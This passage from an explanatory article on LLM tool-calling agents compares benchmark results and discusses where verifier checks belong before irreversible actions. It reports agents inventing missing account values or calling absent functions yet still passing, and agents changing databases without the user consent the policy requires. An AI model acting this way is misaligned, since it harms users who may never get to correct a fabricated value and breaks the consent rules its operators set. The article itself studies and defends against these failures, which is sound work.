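| Model | Asked about the missing detail | Passed | Refused without the function | Passed |
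|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5% | 65.5% | 10.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |

xLAM-2-8b, a model trained specifically to call tools, passes far more often than it takes the right kind of action, so passing doesn't require the right kind of action. The model often invents the missing value or calls the absent function. The benchmark then supplies the missing piece in the next turn, the model recovers, and the final state matches the reference. Qwen3-8B has the reverse problem, because it usually asks for the missing piece but then makes mistakes in the calls that follow.

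A confidence score trained on final outcomes like these would rate a call with an invented account number as acceptable, although a real user may never get the chance to correct the number.

Similarly, the written policy in τ²-bench requires the user's consent before every change to the database, but the benchmark doesn't check whether the agent got it. On airline tasks, Qwen3-14B got consent for 28.8% of its changes, GPT-5 for 98.1%, and GPT-5.4 for all.

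A general instruction to call fewer tools doesn't solve the problem. When software withdrew the first suspicious call and told the model not to use a tool in that turn, models refused or asked questions more often, but task accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the open-weight models, at most 49% of these interruptions came in the turn where a call was wrong.

### Where to put the checks

A check can come at three moments, which the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes:

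| Moment | What a check can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | Reject a bad plan before any harm | Judge steps that depend on results the agent doesn't have yet |
| Before each call | Stop a wrong call | Judge later calls |
| After the task | Find errors to undo or learn from | Prevent harm |

When a judge checks every call, false alarms add up over a task just as errors do. A judge that wrongly holds back 1% of correct calls will interrupt about 18% of twenty-call tasks in which every call is correct.

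A check is most valuable before the first step that nobody can undo. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking before an action because an agent can retry after a wrong refusal, while a wrong action may go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues add that two runs with the same risk of failure can need different treatment. They compare the expected result of stepping in now with that of continuing. Stepping in after the agent opens a wrong file works almost as well as stepping in before, but stepping in after it emails the wrong person may achieve nothing.

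Suppose a task starts with twelve lookups, each right with probability 0.98, and the thirteenth call makes a payment. There is a 22% chance that at least one lookup was wrong. If a lookup returned the wrong invoice, a judge that only compares the payment with the latest result will miss the error, because the amount matches that invoice. The check before the payment should cover the original request, the plan and all the results the payment depends on. If it catches 80% of the tasks with a wrong lookup, about 4% of tasks will still end in a payment based on an error, instead of 22%.

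Developers can make such a check more useful by moving irreversible steps to the end. An agent can write all its emails as drafts and prepare a payment without sending it, so one review covers everything. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) applies a simple version of this in customer service. Its verifier always lets the agent search for a customer's record, but blocks changes to the database until the agent has confirmed who the user is.

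Long tasks need early checks as well as late ones. In ALFWorld, the first error came on average a fifth to a third of the way through, and runs with an early error almost never succeeded. Checking the plan and the first few results takes little compute and could prevent most of the wasted calls. A step limit takes even less. If 95% of a system's successful runs finish within 25 calls, the system can escalate any run that reaches the 26th, regardless of the model's confidence score.

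For very long tasks, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) proposes splitting the work into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. The steps must be simple enough that the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. With three independent attempts per step, each right with probability 0.98, a majority vote would raise the chance of getting all twenty steps of a task right from 67% to 98%. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistake in all three attempts, and voting can't fix a plan that omits a step.
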